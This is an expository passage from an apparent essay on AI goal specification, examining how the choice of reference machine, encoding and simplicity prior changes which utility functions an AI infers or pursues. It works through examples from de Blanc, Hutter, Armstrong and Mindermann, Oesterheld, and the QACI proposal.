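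Changing the reference machine doesn't help either, but the machine matters again if designers try to avoid the problem by ignoring programs above some length. The total is then finite, but a few programs that produce enormous utilities may dominate it. The machine determines which programs fall under the limit, so the act with the highest total may also depend on the machine. No fixed lead in bits protects the choice, because the differences in utility can be large enough to outweigh any lead.

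De Blanc considers several ways to avoid the theorem's result and calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest. Designers could also exclude some computable environments, which would make the agent less general. They could use an uncomputable utility function, and he notes that a utility equal to a history's Kolmogorov complexity is unbounded but has a finite expectation. The utility could also depend on something other than the agent's perceptions. He thinks the assumption that it depends only on perceptions is perhaps the most questionable in the paper, since it resembles caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. Without this assumption, the theorem no longer applies, but convergence still isn't guaranteed.

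Many decision theorists favor bounded utilities for reasons unrelated to program length. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) discusses the St Petersburg gamble, which pays a utility of 2^n with probability 1 in 2^n for every positive whole number n. Each possible payoff adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. A one-half chance of playing the gamble is clearly worse than playing it, and a version with every payoff doubled is clearly better, yet all three have the same infinite expected utility. Many theorists conclude that unbounded utilities are irrational. Others keep them and rank such gambles without giving them numerical values, while *Evaluating the Infinite* uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes. This ranks the three gambles in the expected order but violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory.

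A participant in the online discussion *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* argues that unbounded utilities are acceptable as long as extreme outcomes are improbable enough for expected utilities to exist. This is consistent with de Blanc's theorem, but in his setting a universal prior doesn't meet that condition for any unbounded computable utility function. Anyone with this view has to give up either the universal prior or the computability of the utility function.

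A bounded utility function doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI to utility functions over whole histories and give an example in which an agent can press a button once, at any time t, for a reward of 1 − 1/t. The utility never exceeds 1, but pressing one step later is always better, and never pressing gives 0. They exclude such cases by requiring continuity, which means that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. They prove that an optimal policy then exists. With finitely many actions and perceptions, every continuous utility function is also bounded, so their condition rules out de Blanc's cases too.

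A pool of candidate utility functions can produce infinite totals even if every candidate is bounded. If the pool contains h, it may also contain h multiplied by 2^n for every whole number n. Specifying n takes about 2 · log2(n) bits in a simple prefix-free code, so for n = 100 the weight falls by a factor of about 10,000, while the stakes grow by a factor of about 10^30. The total for irrigation is therefore infinite, and scaled copies of t make the total against it infinite as well. Designers can prevent this by also requiring every candidate to use the same scale, such as 0 to 1.

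A common scale makes the totals finite and limits how large a lead the designers need, but the choice can still depend on the machine. If two acts differ in value by at least 0.01 under h, the difference under any rival is at most 100 times as large, which adds less than 7 bits to the required lead. If the compiler constants sum to 20 bits, a 27-bit lead protects h against a single rival. Against many rivals, h's weight must exceed their combined weight by the same factor, 2^27.

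## How encodings enter, and when they amount to a change of machine

Counting the bits in a utility function requires first choosing how to write it down. Some choices are equivalent to changing the reference machine, so the invariance theorem limits their effect. For other choices, no compiler constant limits how much the weights can change.

### A universal machine as a list of codewords

Rathmanner and Hutter point out that Kolmogorov complexity depends only on what a machine outputs for each input, not on how it is built. A universal machine simulates whichever Turing machine is encoded in its input, so the assignment of codewords to Turing machines determines all of its outputs. Two universal machines that assign codewords to Turing machines in the same way therefore give every string the same complexity, so choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing an encoding of Turing machines.

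Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, build this into their definition. A universal machine U has a prefix-free codeword I(i) for each Turing machine T_i, and

U(I(i)p) = T_i(p).

If U reads random bits, the probability that they begin with I(i) is 2^(−|I(i)|), which is the weight U gives to T_i. Müller's U_bad gives the one-bit codeword 0 to a machine that prints the million coin tosses and adds one bit to every other codeword.

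Rathmanner and Hutter think it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is, but they concede that the core problem remains.

A new notation for utility functions can have the same effect as a new machine. Suppose designers keep U, and a program g translates each string in the new notation into the old one. Let U′ be the machine that runs U and then applies g to the output. A program makes U print the new string for h exactly when it makes U′ print the old one, so

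K_U(new string for h) = K_U′(old string for h).

This requires g to be one-to-one on all strings and computable in both directions. If it is, the compiler constants are at most about the length of the translators. Müller regards such renaming of strings as an ambiguity that no choice of machine can remove.

### Choices that go beyond the machine

Designers can write a policy as a lookup table, a program or a position in a list. If a policy chooses between two acts in each of 1,024 situations, its table has 1,024 bits. A prior based on table length therefore gives every such policy the same weight, however simple it is. But the shortest program that prints the table for "always take the first act" might have only 50 bits, and a prior based on program length would then give that policy more weight than most others. The invariance theorem only compares the lengths of shortest programs on universal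 machines, so it does not bound the difference between these two priors.

If designers count shortest programs in both cases, tables and programs are nearly interchangeable, because one fixed routine turns any program for the policy into its table and another looks up acts in a table. Designers can also encode a function by its position in a list. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) sets the complexity of the i-th function on a list equal to K(i). Each function appears at infinitely many positions, because there are infinitely many ways to program it. If designers use whichever position has the shortest description, the result is an ordinary program length. If they insist on the first position, they need to know which programs compute the same function, and no program can decide that in general. They therefore have no translator between the encodings, and the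 invariance theorem gives no constant.

Rounding merges distinct candidate utility functions. If utilities are rounded to two decimal places, 0.504 and 0.496 both become 0.50, and a function that ranked irrigation slightly above the alternative now ranks them equally. No translator can recover the difference from the rounded values. If numbers are written out digit by digit, the base also matters, because one tenth takes a single digit after the point in decimal but never terminates in binary.

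Designers also have to divide the agent's history into steps. If each step's reward counts 1 percent less than the last, a reward loses half its value after 69 steps. This takes 69 hours if the steps are hours and 69 days if they are days, so designers who choose different step lengths specify different goals. Other effects of step length are milder. Hutter shows that after n identical symbols, the universal prior gives a change a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. It therefore gives a higher probability to the sun not rising after 2^20 sunrises than after a comparable random number of them. Counting in hours instead of days changes this probability only by a constant factor, because a short program converts between them. How designers encode rewards can also matter, for instance if high rewards are simpler to write than low ones.

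A goal with two parts can be described jointly or separately. The shortest program that prints two copies of a string is only slightly longer than the shortest program for one copy, but describing each copy separately takes twice as many bits. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) try to infer a person's reward function together with a planner, the rule that turns the reward function into behavior, and they measure the complexity of the pair jointly. If both parts use the same 10,000-bit model of human concepts, a joint description includes the model once. Separate descriptions include it twice, which divides the pair's weight by another 2^10,000. The gap grows with the amount of shared material, so no constant bounds it, and switching between joint and separate descriptions is not a change of machine.

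Describing a pair's planner and reward function separately also favors some pairs over others. One of Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs combines a reward function that is always zero with a planner that outputs the person's actual behavior whatever the reward. These two parts share almost nothing, so describing them separately hardly changes the pair's weight. The parts of a psychologically realistic pair probably share a great deal, so that pair would lose weight.

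### What Hutter's invariance results cover

An older rule for choosing priors, the principle of indifference, gives every possibility the same probability. Its answers depend on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose an unknown fraction θ of the balls in an urn are black. The probability that θ is below 1/4 is 1/4 if all values of θ are equally likely, but 1/2 if all values of √θ are equally likely. Rathmanner and Hutter give a similar example with 1,000 draws. The probability of drawing exactly 500 black balls is 1/1,001 if every possible number of black balls is equally likely, but about 1/40 if every sequence of draws is equally likely.

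Hutter shows that the universal prior largely avoids this problem. Let f be a computable one-to-one rule that turns the old parameter into the new one. A program for θ, combined with a program for f, produces f(θ), and so

K(f(θ)) ≤ K(θ) + K(f) + a constant.

The argument also works in reverse, so switching parameters multiplies or divides a weight by at most about 2^(K(f)), apart from a further constant factor. Hutter calls this reparametrisation invariance.

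Regrouping invariance extends the result to rules that merge several cases into one. Suppose ornithologists who used to record ravens as black or not black start recording them as black, white or colored. Under indifference over the three proportions, the probability that most ravens are black falls from 1/2 to 1/4, although nobody has seen a raven. For the universal prior, Hutter proves that

Σ 2^(−K(x)) = 2^(−K(y)), up to a constant factor,

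where the sum runs over all x that a simple rule f merges into y. The reason is that a large total weight for y would itself guarantee y a short program. A utility function with thousands of different spellings therefore doesn't gain much weight from their number.

These constants are large enough to change a goal. Hutter counts an additive constant of 100 as reasonable, and perhaps even one of 2^30, whereas Alice's two candidates were only 5 bits apart. A difference of 100 bits changes a prior weight by a factor of about 10^30, and a difference of 2^30 bits changes it by a factor with more than 300 million digits. The results also apply only to simple computable rules and assume a fixed reference machine. Hutter lists the constants and the dependence on the machine among the problems of the approach.

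For short sequences, he proposes supplying background knowledge y, up to the whole of science, and measuring complexity given y. He argues that extra knowledge never misleads a predictor, because it can lengthen the true hypothesis by at most a constant. That bound isn't enough for a goal, because y can shorten one hypothesis more than another. If y shortens h by 10 bits and t by 30, the odds shift towards t by a factor of about a million, even though h is simpler too.

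### Random programs and weighted mixtures

Designers who assign weights to hypotheses directly, instead of choosing a code, end up with the same set of priors. The code-based construction feeds random bits to a universal machine and takes the probability that the output begins with x. The direct construction is a universal mixture whose weights a program can approximate from below. Its hypotheses include programs that may stop printing, so the probabilities of the next bit can sum to less than one. Researchers already knew that the two constructions agree up to constant factors. Wood and colleagues prove that every prior of one kind exactly equals some prior of the other, except for the value at the empty string.

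The weights 2^(−|I(i)|) turn a machine into a mixture. The reverse construction splits each weight into powers of one half. For example, a weight of 3/8 becomes 1/4 + 1/8, so that hypothesis gets two codewords, of 2 and 3 bits. Because the weights sum to at most one, there is a prefix-free code with all the required lengths, and the machine that uses it reproduces the mixture. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, noticed that the proof assumed that the construction covers every machine, and he repaired the proof.

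Choosing the weights by hand is therefore another way of choosing a machine. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) states that the relative prior probabilities of any finite set of hypotheses depend entirely on the description language.

Sterkenburg also shows that universal machines can produce the same set of priors without weighting programs by 2^(−L). Suppose each input bit comes from a biased coin that gives 1 with 90 percent probability. A program of ten 1s then has a probability of about 35 percent, while the one-bit program 0 has only 10 percent. Shorter programs are no longer always more probable, yet the set of priors is exactly the same. The same prior can therefore favor short programs on one machine and programs with many 1s on another. Sterkenburg concludes that this weakens the usual link between the universal prior and Occam's razor.

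Some priors satisfy the dominance inequality, and so have the same kind of guarantee for prediction, but do not come from any universal machine. A universal machine can imitate a program that prints x and then stops, so its prior loses some probability after every x. Wood and colleagues construct a dominant prior that gives 0 and 1 a probability of exactly one half each as the first bit. This prior loses nothing at that step, so no universal machine can produce it. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, explains that a machine that always begins by printing a bit cannot imitate one that never prints anything. Designers who ask only for dominance therefore have more priors to choose from than universal machines provide.

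Young also proves that mixtures over all universal machines form the same class. Averaging over machines requires a weight for each one, and any choice of weights is equivalent to choosing a single machine.

### Four goals in two codes

An invented example shows how far two reasonable codes can differ. Each morning, Alice's plants are healthy (H) or not, and she tends them (T) or doesn't. Let M, for "match", be true when H and T are both true or both false. Four candidate utility functions each assign 1 to some outcomes and 0 to the rest.

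Code A has symbols for H, T, "equal" and "and". Code B has M instead of T. Every symbol takes 2 bits, and an operator comes before the two things it combines, which makes both codes prefix-free. The weights are 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits, rescaled to sum to 100 percent.

| Utility is 1 when | Code A | Bits | Weight | Code B | Bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the plants are healthy | H | 2 | 47.1% | H | 2 | 47.1% |
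| Alice tends them | T | 2 | 47.1% | equal H M | 6 | 2.9% |
| both or neither | equal H T | 6 | 2.9% | M | 2 | 47.1% |
| both | and H T | 6 | 2.9% | and H M | 6 | 2.9% |

Suppose a frost has killed the plants. The AI can leave the bed for Alice to tend or clear it away, so that she has nothing to tend. The first and last functions give 0 in either case. The second favors leaving the bed, and the third favors clearing it. The AI leaves the bed under code A and clears it under code B, at odds of 16 to 1 in both cases. The codes have the same number of symbols of equal length, and they can express the same things.

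In these bare notations, the gap can also grow without limit. A formula that contains T a hundred times may be 400 bits longer in code B, because each T becomes three symbols. A programming language would avoid this by defining T once at the start, which adds a fixed number of bits. But even 8 extra bits would be as large as the shift in the table.

### Goodman's grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same symmetry in 1955. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) presents his puzzle with two hypotheses about emeralds. The first is that all emeralds are green, and the second is that they are green before January 1, 2030, and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits both hypotheses, and the first seems simpler. Now suppose a language has the word "grue" for things that are green before that date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" for the reverse.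 In that language, the second hypothesis is "all emeralds are grue", while the first becomes "all emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards". M is like "grue" in the example of Alice's garden, because T and M are each simple in one code and compound in the other.

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, stresses that an answer has to cover more than the word "grue". *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) includes grue among the problems for Solomonoff's theory. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* describes a "gruesome" universal machine on which a string of zeros followed by ones is simpler than a string of only zeros.

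A standard reply is that data eventually correct a poor choice of language, as they correct a poor choice of machine, but this applies to predictions and not to goals. Someone who expects emeralds to be grue will learn otherwise in January 2030. An AI that values grue stones will switch from collecting green ones to collecting blue ones in 2030, and no fact about emeralds will count against its goal.

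## Inferring what someone wants by simplicity

Several formal proposals infer what somebody wants by looking for the simplest goals that explain their behavior.

### Preference utilitarianism in a cellular automaton

Preference utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total satisfaction of everyone's preferences. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) defines it for a purely physical world, in which nothing is labeled as a person or a preference. The world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that each have one of finitely many states, with a fixed rule that updates them at every time step. A structure is any pattern on a finite set of cells at a particular time, so a person, a stone and the left half of a stone would all be structures.

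For each structure s and each utility function u over complete histories, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that u is what s wants:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s).

P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen to put s there. It is high if s is good at increasing u, but lower if many other structures would do just as well. So a structure doesn't count as wanting more entropy merely because entropy increases around it. P(u) is the prior, and Oesterheld suggests using Solomonoff's. P(s) is the sum of P(s | u) · P(u) over all utility functions.

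The welfare of s in a history h is then a weighted sum,

Σ P(u | s) · u(h),

and the value of the history is the total welfare of all structures at all time steps. Structures that want nothing are supposed to drop out because most of their probability goes to constant utility functions, which never affect a decision.

The choice of reference machine affects P(u), which is about 2^(−K_U(u)), and through it the denominator P(s), the weights in each structure's welfare and the total. Oesterheld calls the priors "ultimately subjective" and says that they remain parameters of his ethical imperative. He also says that there is no actual utility function behind the probabilities, only the structure itself. So more evidence can't bring the results from two machines closer to a true answer, and the evidence about s is just one finite pattern anyway.

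The choice of machine also affects which things count morally. Suppose a thermostat is 1,000 times as probable given the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees as it is given a constant utility function, and these are the only candidates. If the constant function's program is 10 bits shorter than the temperature goal's, the odds are about even, and the thermostat's preference gets roughly half weight. If another machine makes the constant function's program 20 bits shorter, the weight falls to about 0.1 percent. A billion thermostats then count as much as a million structures whose preferences are certain, compared with 500 million on the first machine. Oesterheld worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total, and he notes that this is hard to check because the formula is uncomputable.

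### Planners and reward functions

Oesterheld's P(s | u) assumes that agents are roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what simplicity can achieve without that assumption. They define a planner as any function that turns a reward function into a policy, even a policy that pursues the reward badly. A planner and a reward function are compatible if the planner turns the reward function into the person's actual policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows this policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation can't help.

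Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because one can combine it with a planner that outputs the person's policy whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result. They add a theorem by Everitt and colleagues about an AI that doesn't know the reward function. Whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its shortfall from the best policy at least half the largest shortfall possible.

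The ambiguity is much smaller if the planner is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that if people choose optimally apart from a known kind of noise, their behavior determines the reward function except for a potential. A potential is roughly a bonus for being in certain states that cancels out when the person plans ahead. Watching the same person in other environments can reduce this ambiguity, but it doesn't necessarily help if the planner is unknown.

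### Alice and the wet soil

An example world has two states and two acts. Each morning the soil is dry or wet, and Alice can either water her plants or not. She always waters them.

Four of the reward functions give 1 to the act they favor in each state and −1 to the other, and a fifth gives 0 to everything. A planner maps each of these five functions to one of four policies, so there are 4^5 = 1,024 planners. A planner is compatible with a reward function if it maps that function to "always water". It can map the other four to any policies, so each reward function has 4^4 = 256 compatible planners, for a total of 1,280 compatible pairs. Counting pairs therefore gives no reason to prefer any reward function.

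The table shows one pair for each. The last two columns give its length in two invented codes.

| Favored act (dry / wet) | Planner | An AI with this reward function | Plain code, bits | Rigged code, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water / water | follow the reward | waters every morning | 6 | 7 |
| water / skip | follow the reward if dry, water if wet | waters only dry soil | 10 | 1 |
| skip / water | oppose the reward if dry, water if wet | waters only wet soil | 10 | 11 |
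| skip / skip | oppose the reward | never waters | 6 | 7 |
| none | water whatever the reward | has no preference | 6 | 7 |

The intended pair is water / skip, in which Alice wants healthy plants but waters wet soil out of habit. Most people who know that wet soil rots roots would choose this pair. The skip / water pair reverses the signs of the intended pair's planner and reward function, so that Alice wants her plants to die and is bad at killing them.

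Armstrong and Mindermann call the other three pairs degenerate. In the water / water pair, Alice is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what she does. In the skip / skip pair, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst act. In the last pair, she values nothing and waters anyway.

All five pairs predict Alice's behavior perfectly, but an AI would act differently on each. Suppose dry and wet mornings are equally common. An AI that always waters averages 1 per morning under water / water and −1 under skip / skip, where the best policy averages 1. That shortfall of 2 is the largest possible. An AI that tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to water averages 0 under every reward function, so its shortfall is never more than 1. No policy has a better worst case, and 1 is half the maximum shortfall, as in the theorem by Everitt and colleagues.

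The plain code describes planners and reward functions separately. One bit records whether the same rule applies in both states, and each rule takes two more bits, so a planner or reward function takes 3 bits if it has one rule and 5 if it has two. Each degenerate pair therefore takes 6 bits in total, and the intended pair takes 10. With the usual weights of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits, each degenerate pair gets 16 times the weight of the intended pair. The intended pair and its negation get the same weight. If each rule takes three bits instead of two, the totals become 8 and 14 bits, and the ranking is the same.

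### Why the degenerate pairs are simple

A real person's policy would take far more than a few bits to describe, but Armstrong and Mindermann's argument doesn't depend on its length:

1. Take the simplest compatible pair. A short program can apply its planner to its reward function and obtain the policy.
2. Other short programs turn the policy into each degenerate pair. One wraps it in a planner that ignores its input and adds a reward of zero. Another writes a reward function that pays 1 for doing what the policy does, and adds a planner that always takes the act with the highest immediate reward. Reversing both signs in that pair gives the remaining one.
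3. Each degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest compatible pair by at most the length of these short programs.

The same reversal of signs turns the intended pair into its negation, so those two also have similar lengths.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Adding running time to the measure penalises the pair that rewards doing what the policy does only if the planner has to run the policy once for every possible act. A planner that can read the reward function's code can recognise this form and run the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward function to have similar lengths still allows a new degenerate pair, whose reward function gives zero reward in some states and rewards following the policy in the rest.

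### Reasonable languages and rigged ones

The argument needs a language with short programs for these conversions. Armstrong and Mindermann turn this requirement into a definition. There are four conversions. Three of them replace a pair (p, R) with a degenerate pair for the same policy, and the fourth reverses the signs of both p and R. A language L is c-reasonable if

K_L(converted pair) − K_L(p, R) ≤ c

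for every pair and every conversion. A language is reasonable if it meets this condition for a c that seems low enough intuitively. In the plain code, no conversion ever makes a pair longer, so c is 0.

They concede that their result is false in some languages. For example, one could choose a language in which the code for the intended pair is just 0, while every other pair has an extremely long code. They describe what makes a language reasonable as a long-standing open problem. The invariance theorem doesn't exclude this rigged language, just as it doesn't exclude Müller's U_bad.

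The rigged code in the table is a mild version. It gives the intended pair the code 0 and puts a 1 in front of every other code. The intended pair's code is now 6 bits shorter than each degenerate pair's, which favors it 64 to 1, and 10 bits shorter than its own negation's, which favors it about 1,000 to 1. However, reversing the intended pair's signs lengthens its code from 1 bit to 11, so the smallest c for the rigged code is 10.

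The same trade-off holds in every language. By the definition, the intended pair can be at most c bits shorter than the negated pair or any degenerate pair. If a language favors the intended pair over its negation by a million to one, c must be at least 20. Anyone designing a language to favor the intended pair this strongly must already know which pair is right, so they could simply write down the reward function.

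A language can also contain part of the answer. Suppose it has a built-in command for finding the best act but needs a long program to find the worst. The intended pair would then tend to have a shorter description than its negation. Choosing such a language amounts to assuming that people usually pursue what they value, which is sensible but doesn't follow from their behavior. The assumption also doesn't help rule out the water / water pair, in which Alice perfectly pursues what she values.

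Short interpreters between ordinary languages guarantee that the degenerate pairs have similar lengths in all these languages. This doesn't solve the problem, because preferring shorter pairs can still lead to the wrong reward function in all of them.

Ordinary languages might disagree even about the sign of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call two pairs comparable if their lengths differ by at most c, but a gap of c bits means odds of 2^c to 1. If c is 20, one reasonable language could favor the intended pair over its negation by about a million to one, while another could favor the negation by as much. An AI that acts on the more probable pair would then save or kill Alice's plants depending on the language.

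### Is the intended pair really more complex?

The proof doesn't rule out that the intended pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't and give three informal arguments.

The intended pair contains a great deal of information about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human preferences would have to specify how large this effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain almost no information about bias, because in two of them the person never makes a mistake and in the third every act is a mistake.

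Judgments about bias also seem to depend on who makes them. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behavior differently. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a choice puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the policy doesn't determine these judgments, describing a particular set of them takes extra bits. Finally, people have long looked for a simple way to derive preferences from behavior, and nobody has found one.

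One objection is that these arguments show only that the intended pair is complex, when they need to show that it is more complex than the shortest program for the policy. Perhaps a person's brain combines something like a reward function with something like a planner, and the shortest program for the person's behavior does the same. The intended pair would then be about as simple as any pair can be, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they are built from the policy.

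One reply is that the intended pair determines both the policy and a complicated record of how mistaken each act is. If no short program can compute that record from the policy, the pair must be longer than the policy. The disagreement is therefore about whether such a program exists, and nobody has found one or proved that there isn't one.

A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) raised a related problem with the submitted version of the paper, which assumed that describing the policy together with its biases takes more than 5C extra bits, where C is a constant that depends on the language. The reviewer objected that this assumption could be very strong, because the paper gave no upper limit for C, and that the factor of 5 seemed chosen to make the proof work. The reviewer later found the response to these objections convincing and raised the score. In the final paper,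 the claim is a conjecture.

If the conjecture is false, simplicity might favor the intended pair over the degenerate ones, but by at most c bits. The negated pair would still be a problem, since the proof of that problem doesn't depend on the conjecture.

Another objection is that the argument would also discredit Occam's razor in physics, since one could describe the universe as an empty starting state plus a law that lists everything that happens. Armstrong's blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers with a similar case, a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists could use either theory because both make the same predictions, but an AI has to act on one of the explanations of Alice's behavior.

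A different NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that people usually infer rewards in order to perform a task as well as the person they observe, and that existing methods come close enough without finding the true reward. This is a fair defense if the AI only has to copy Alice, since all five pairs produce the same watering, but not if the AI is supposed to stop her from overwatering.

### Agents and devices

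One can infer whether a system wants anything before inferring what it wants. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe a system either as a device, which follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent, which tries to maximise a utility function. They start with equal odds and use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device. AlphaGo's policy network is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way.

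In the idealised version, each device and each utility function has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length on a chosen reference machine. The choice of machine limits the odds that a system is an agent rather than a device, however long it acts like an agent. The devices include every program that consists of a planner plus a utility function, so if the planner takes i bits, the devices as a group give any behavior at least 2^(−i) times the probability that the agents give it. The odds can therefore never exceed 2^i. With a 10-bit planner, the limit is about 1,000 to 1, and it is higher on a reference machine where the planner takes more bits. Orseau and colleagues note that the effect of the prior quickly disappears as evidence accumulates, which is true of predictions but not of these odds.

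They also consider a speed prior, which penalises programs that take a long time to run. This removes much of the advantage that devices get from imitating agents, but it doesn't penalise the time agents spend planning, so everything may look like an agent instead. As a possible correction, they suggest giving a utility function of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−2ℓ). A 20-bit utility function then starts with a weight of about 10^(−12) instead of 10^(−6). They don't derive the factor of 2 from any principle, and it can determine whether a system counts as having a goal.

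Their experiments use a small grid with four balloons as equally probable possible goals, so program length plays no part. The odds are hundreds of millions to one that a triangle running in circles for 25 steps is a device, and about 940 to 1 that a triangle going straight to the magenta balloon is an agent. Odds of 940 to 1 are just under 10 bits, so a prior that favored devices by 10 bits would make the second case about even.

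Orseau and colleagues call the probability subjective because it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that whether a system has a goal depends on an arbitrary choice of reference frame, which includes a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones. Without such a principle, a rock counts as having the goal of rolling downhill, and a reward that is always zero explains every system's behaviour. They list Occam's razor among the principles that people have tried. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work.

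### Assumptions about the person

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation alone cannot establish. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Since the no-free-lunch result applies to people too, they must share assumptions beyond simplicity.

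One possible assumption is about how a person reaches a decision. In one of their examples, a poker player calls a bet. She may want the money and believe, from the cards, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that his hand is better. These reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could see that her decision used the cards and not his confidence, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But this works only if we have correctly identified which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent his confidence.

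Researchers now mostly accept that some assumption is necessary and study how much each one achieves. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict rewards from behavior, using tasks where the reward is already known, and then applies it to new tasks. The behavior can be arbitrarily bad, and nobody has to specify a planner, but people must make the same kinds of mistakes in the new tasks as in the training examples. The method scores close to the maximum on an earlier benchmark for suboptimal behavior. However, the true rewards it needs for training are easier to obtain for moving a robot arm than for a person's values.

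Designers could instead assume a planner, but Schwarzer and colleagues cite several results showing that this can fail badly. In environments with continuous actions, even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward function.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible behavior, and keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. In the garden example, suppose designers declare that Alice chooses wrongly on at most half of all mornings. This rules out only skip / skip. If they also declare that a neighbor who waters only dry soil wants the same things as Alice and never makes a mistake, only the intended reward function and the reward of zero remain. Any constant reward,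 such as zero, satisfies every limit, so Kim and colleagues need additional rules to exclude constant rewards. If a declared limit is too strict, the method can also exclude the true reward function.

A person who is still learning poses a further difficulty. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two assumptions about such a person. One is that the person's average shortfall per step shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which act is best by copying the person's latest choice, but no method can guarantee good estimates of how much better it is than the others. The other is that the person comes to choose better acts more often, according to a fixed formula. An observer can then work out the size of the rewards from how often the person chooses each act, except for a constant that could be added to all of them. Designers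 can therefore draw a stronger or weaker conclusion from the same behavior, depending on which assumption they make.

More data of the same kind can't replace these assumptions. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies people who compare pairs of options, as human raters do when training language models. Their choices depend on the rewards, on how much attention they pay and on a default leaning towards one option. For any rewards, some set of default leanings explains the choices exactly, so neither a Bayesian prior nor a larger sample can recover the true rewards without further restrictions.

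*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this more generally for an AI that has only a record of someone's past. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same record, but the person prefers a different action in each. Any method that uses only the record must fail at least half the time in one of the worlds, however long the record is. Alice could say that she waters wet soil out of habit, but this helps only if the AI already assumes that she reports her preferences reliably.

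## Goals that must locate a person or an observer in a described world

The methods for inferring what Alice wants all start with a record of behavior already labeled as hers. A goal written entirely in mathematics has no such label, so it must describe a universe and then specify which part of it is Alice, or which observers' welfare counts. Several proposals do this with a weighted mixture of every program that could pick out the right part, giving shorter programs more weight. Program length depends on the reference machine, so changing the machine can change whom an AI serves as well as what it infers that person wants.

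### The question-answer counterfactual interval

The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) defines a goal by what a person would have written in reply to a different question. Suppose Alice's computer generates a gigabyte of random data, the "question", and shows it to her. A day later she sends back a file, the "answer". The random data almost certainly appear nowhere else by chance, so they mark one place and time in the universe. The AI's goal depends on the answer Alice would have sent if the question had instead been a request for a good way to score the AI's actions.

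Leake and Persson, of the AI alignment group Orthogonal, formalise this with a distribution K⁻, which they call Kolmogorov simplicity. They leave its exact definition open but require that every object has a positive weight, that the weights sum to 1, and that simpler objects get more weight. Repeated information should count only once, so that the pair (x, x) weighs almost as much as x alone.

They suggest one possible formula. Run a universal machine on an input i, and suppose the tape shows x after n steps. This contributes

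1 / (2^|i| · (n + 1))²

to the weight of x, where |i| is the length of the input. Adding up the contributions and rescaling them gives K⁻. Because of the square, each extra bit divides a contribution by 4 instead of 2. For any n, the 2^L inputs of L bits contribute at most 2^L · 4^(−L) = 2^(−L) between them, so the total is finite even without a prefix-free code. Doubling the running time costs about as much as adding a bit.

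The invariance theorem does not cover this formula, because the formula penalizes running time. An interpreter of c bits divides weights by 4^c, but it also slows programs down. If it squares the number of steps, as can happen when a one-tape machine simulates a two-tape machine, the weight of a million-step program falls by a further factor of 10^12, as much as if the interpreter were 20 bits longer. Longer computations lose more, so the interpreter's length no longer limits how much weights can differ between machines.

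### From a universe to a score

QACI begins with a prior over universes. Each universe is a run of a universal quantum Turing machine from some initial tape, and because the machine is universal, some tape produces our physics. If the tape reads as the binary number N, its weight is proportional to 1/(N + 1)², so a tape one bit longer has roughly a quarter of the weight. This is a simplicity prior separate from K⁻, and the choice of quantum machine determines how long a tape our universe needs. Within a universe, a moment's weight also falls with the square of the number of steps. Leake and Persson chose this slow decline hoping that our moment's weight would not be exponentially small.

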